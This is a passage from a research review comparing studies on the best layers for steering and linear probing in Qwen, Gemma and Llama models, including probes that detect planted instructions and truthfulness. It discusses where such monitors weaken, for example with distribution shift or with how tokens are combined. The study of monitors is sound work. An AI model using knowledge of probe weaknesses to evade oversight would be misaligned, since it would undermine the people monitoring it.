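In three of the other four pairs, the best layer is earlier in the tuned version than in the base version, and in the fourth it is the same. The largest gap, 45 against 25 in Qwen-2.5-32B, is uncertain. From the errors Xu reports for 300 prompts, we estimate a standard error of about 0.1 for a score based on 100 prompts. The tuned Qwen models score about 3.0 without steering on separate test prompts, and their best-layer scores are only about 0.2 higher. Xu also describes the base and tuned curves for Qwen-2.5 as nearly overlapping. The tuned Gemma models have clear peaks, so their best layers are more certain.

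Xu also looked for a quicker way to find the best layer by comparing the direction at successive layers. The direction changes quickly at first and then stabilises, and Xu states that the best layers consistently fall near the point where it does. The paper's figures support this only loosely, because the best layer in the tuned models comes 6 to 21 layers before that point. In Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, for example, the direction stabilises at layer 46, but steering works best at layer 25.

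### What moves the best layer

The relative depth of the best layer does not change consistently with model size. For steering towards analogies, it falls from 0.64 to 0.39 as the tuned Qwen-2.5 models grow from 7 to 32 billion parameters, though the layer number barely changes between the two larger models, at 24 and 25. For detecting wrong answers in Qwen3, it rises with size, from 0.68 to 0.83 when measured before the answer. The trends may differ partly because one comes from steering and the other from probing, and the best layers for Qwen-2.5 are uncertain. Neither result supports a general rule for predicting a large model's best layer from a small model's.

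The clearest evidence that the best layer depends on model family is the difference Odonnat and colleagues found between Qwen3 and the other two families. In Sadeghi and Becker's study, the layer with the best average AUROC over the three concepts is also deepest in Qwen, at a relative depth of 0.56, compared with 0.50 in Gemma and 0.44 in Llama. But Qwen's average is only 0.003 lower at a depth of 0.44. The two studies also used different generations of Qwen, so they only weakly support each other.

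Post-training can change how a concept affects the output without creating the information that a probe reads. The maximum cosine similarity between the base and tuned models' directions for analogy is 0.94 to 0.97 in Qwen-2.5, but only 0.37 to 0.66 in Gemma-2. Xu relates this difference to instruction data, which Qwen's developers used in pretraining and Gemma-2's developers excluded. Probes for planted instructions already reached AUROCs of 0.964 on the base version of Qwen3-8B and 0.945 on the base version of Qwen3.5-9B.

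Training on the probed task could also move the best layer towards the end. Odonnat and colleagues found that intermediate layers of a pretrained vision model were best for images unlike those seen in pretraining, but after fine-tuning on the task, accuracy rose steadily towards the final layers. A model trained heavily for honesty might change similarly, but none of these studies tests that for values.

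The best layer can depend more on the concept being probed than on the model. In Qwen3.5-9B, the best layer was 2 for planted instructions, 16 for truthfulness and 18 for "unknown". The difference between layers 16 and 18 is negligible, but layer 2 is clearly too early for the other two concepts. Even at layer 4, the AUROC is only 0.874 for truthfulness and 0.764 for "unknown", compared with 0.966 and 0.948 at their best layers. Planted instructions may be detectable from wording or format, which would explain why an early layer is enough.

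The best layer may also depend on how much the texts a probe is used on differ from its training texts. Odonnat and colleagues trained probes on vision models using clean images, then tested them on increasingly distorted ones. The best depth became shallower as the distortion increased. If language models behave the same way, a layer chosen using texts similar to the training texts could be too deep for monitoring different ones.

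**Token position.** Mrykhin and Malykh found that the median best layer was the same before and after the answer in each of the two smaller Qwen3 models, but moved from layer 53 to layer 57 in the largest. The signal for planted instructions was strongest and most consistent near the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and weakened after the model wrote its next tool call.

The way researchers combine tokens can change a score by more than the choice of layer does. At Sadeghi and Becker's fixed layers, using the highest score over all tokens instead of the last token's score lowered the AUROC by 0.04 to 0.10 for both truthfulness and sentiment in all three models. This loss is larger than the variation across the whole plateau of layers. Part of it arises because they estimated the direction from last tokens and then applied it to every token, so a direction estimated from all tokens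 might do better. Averaging the activations over all tokens lowered the AUROC for truthfulness by 0.007 to 0.016 and raised it for sentiment by 0.006 to 0.015, although the gains were not statistically significant.
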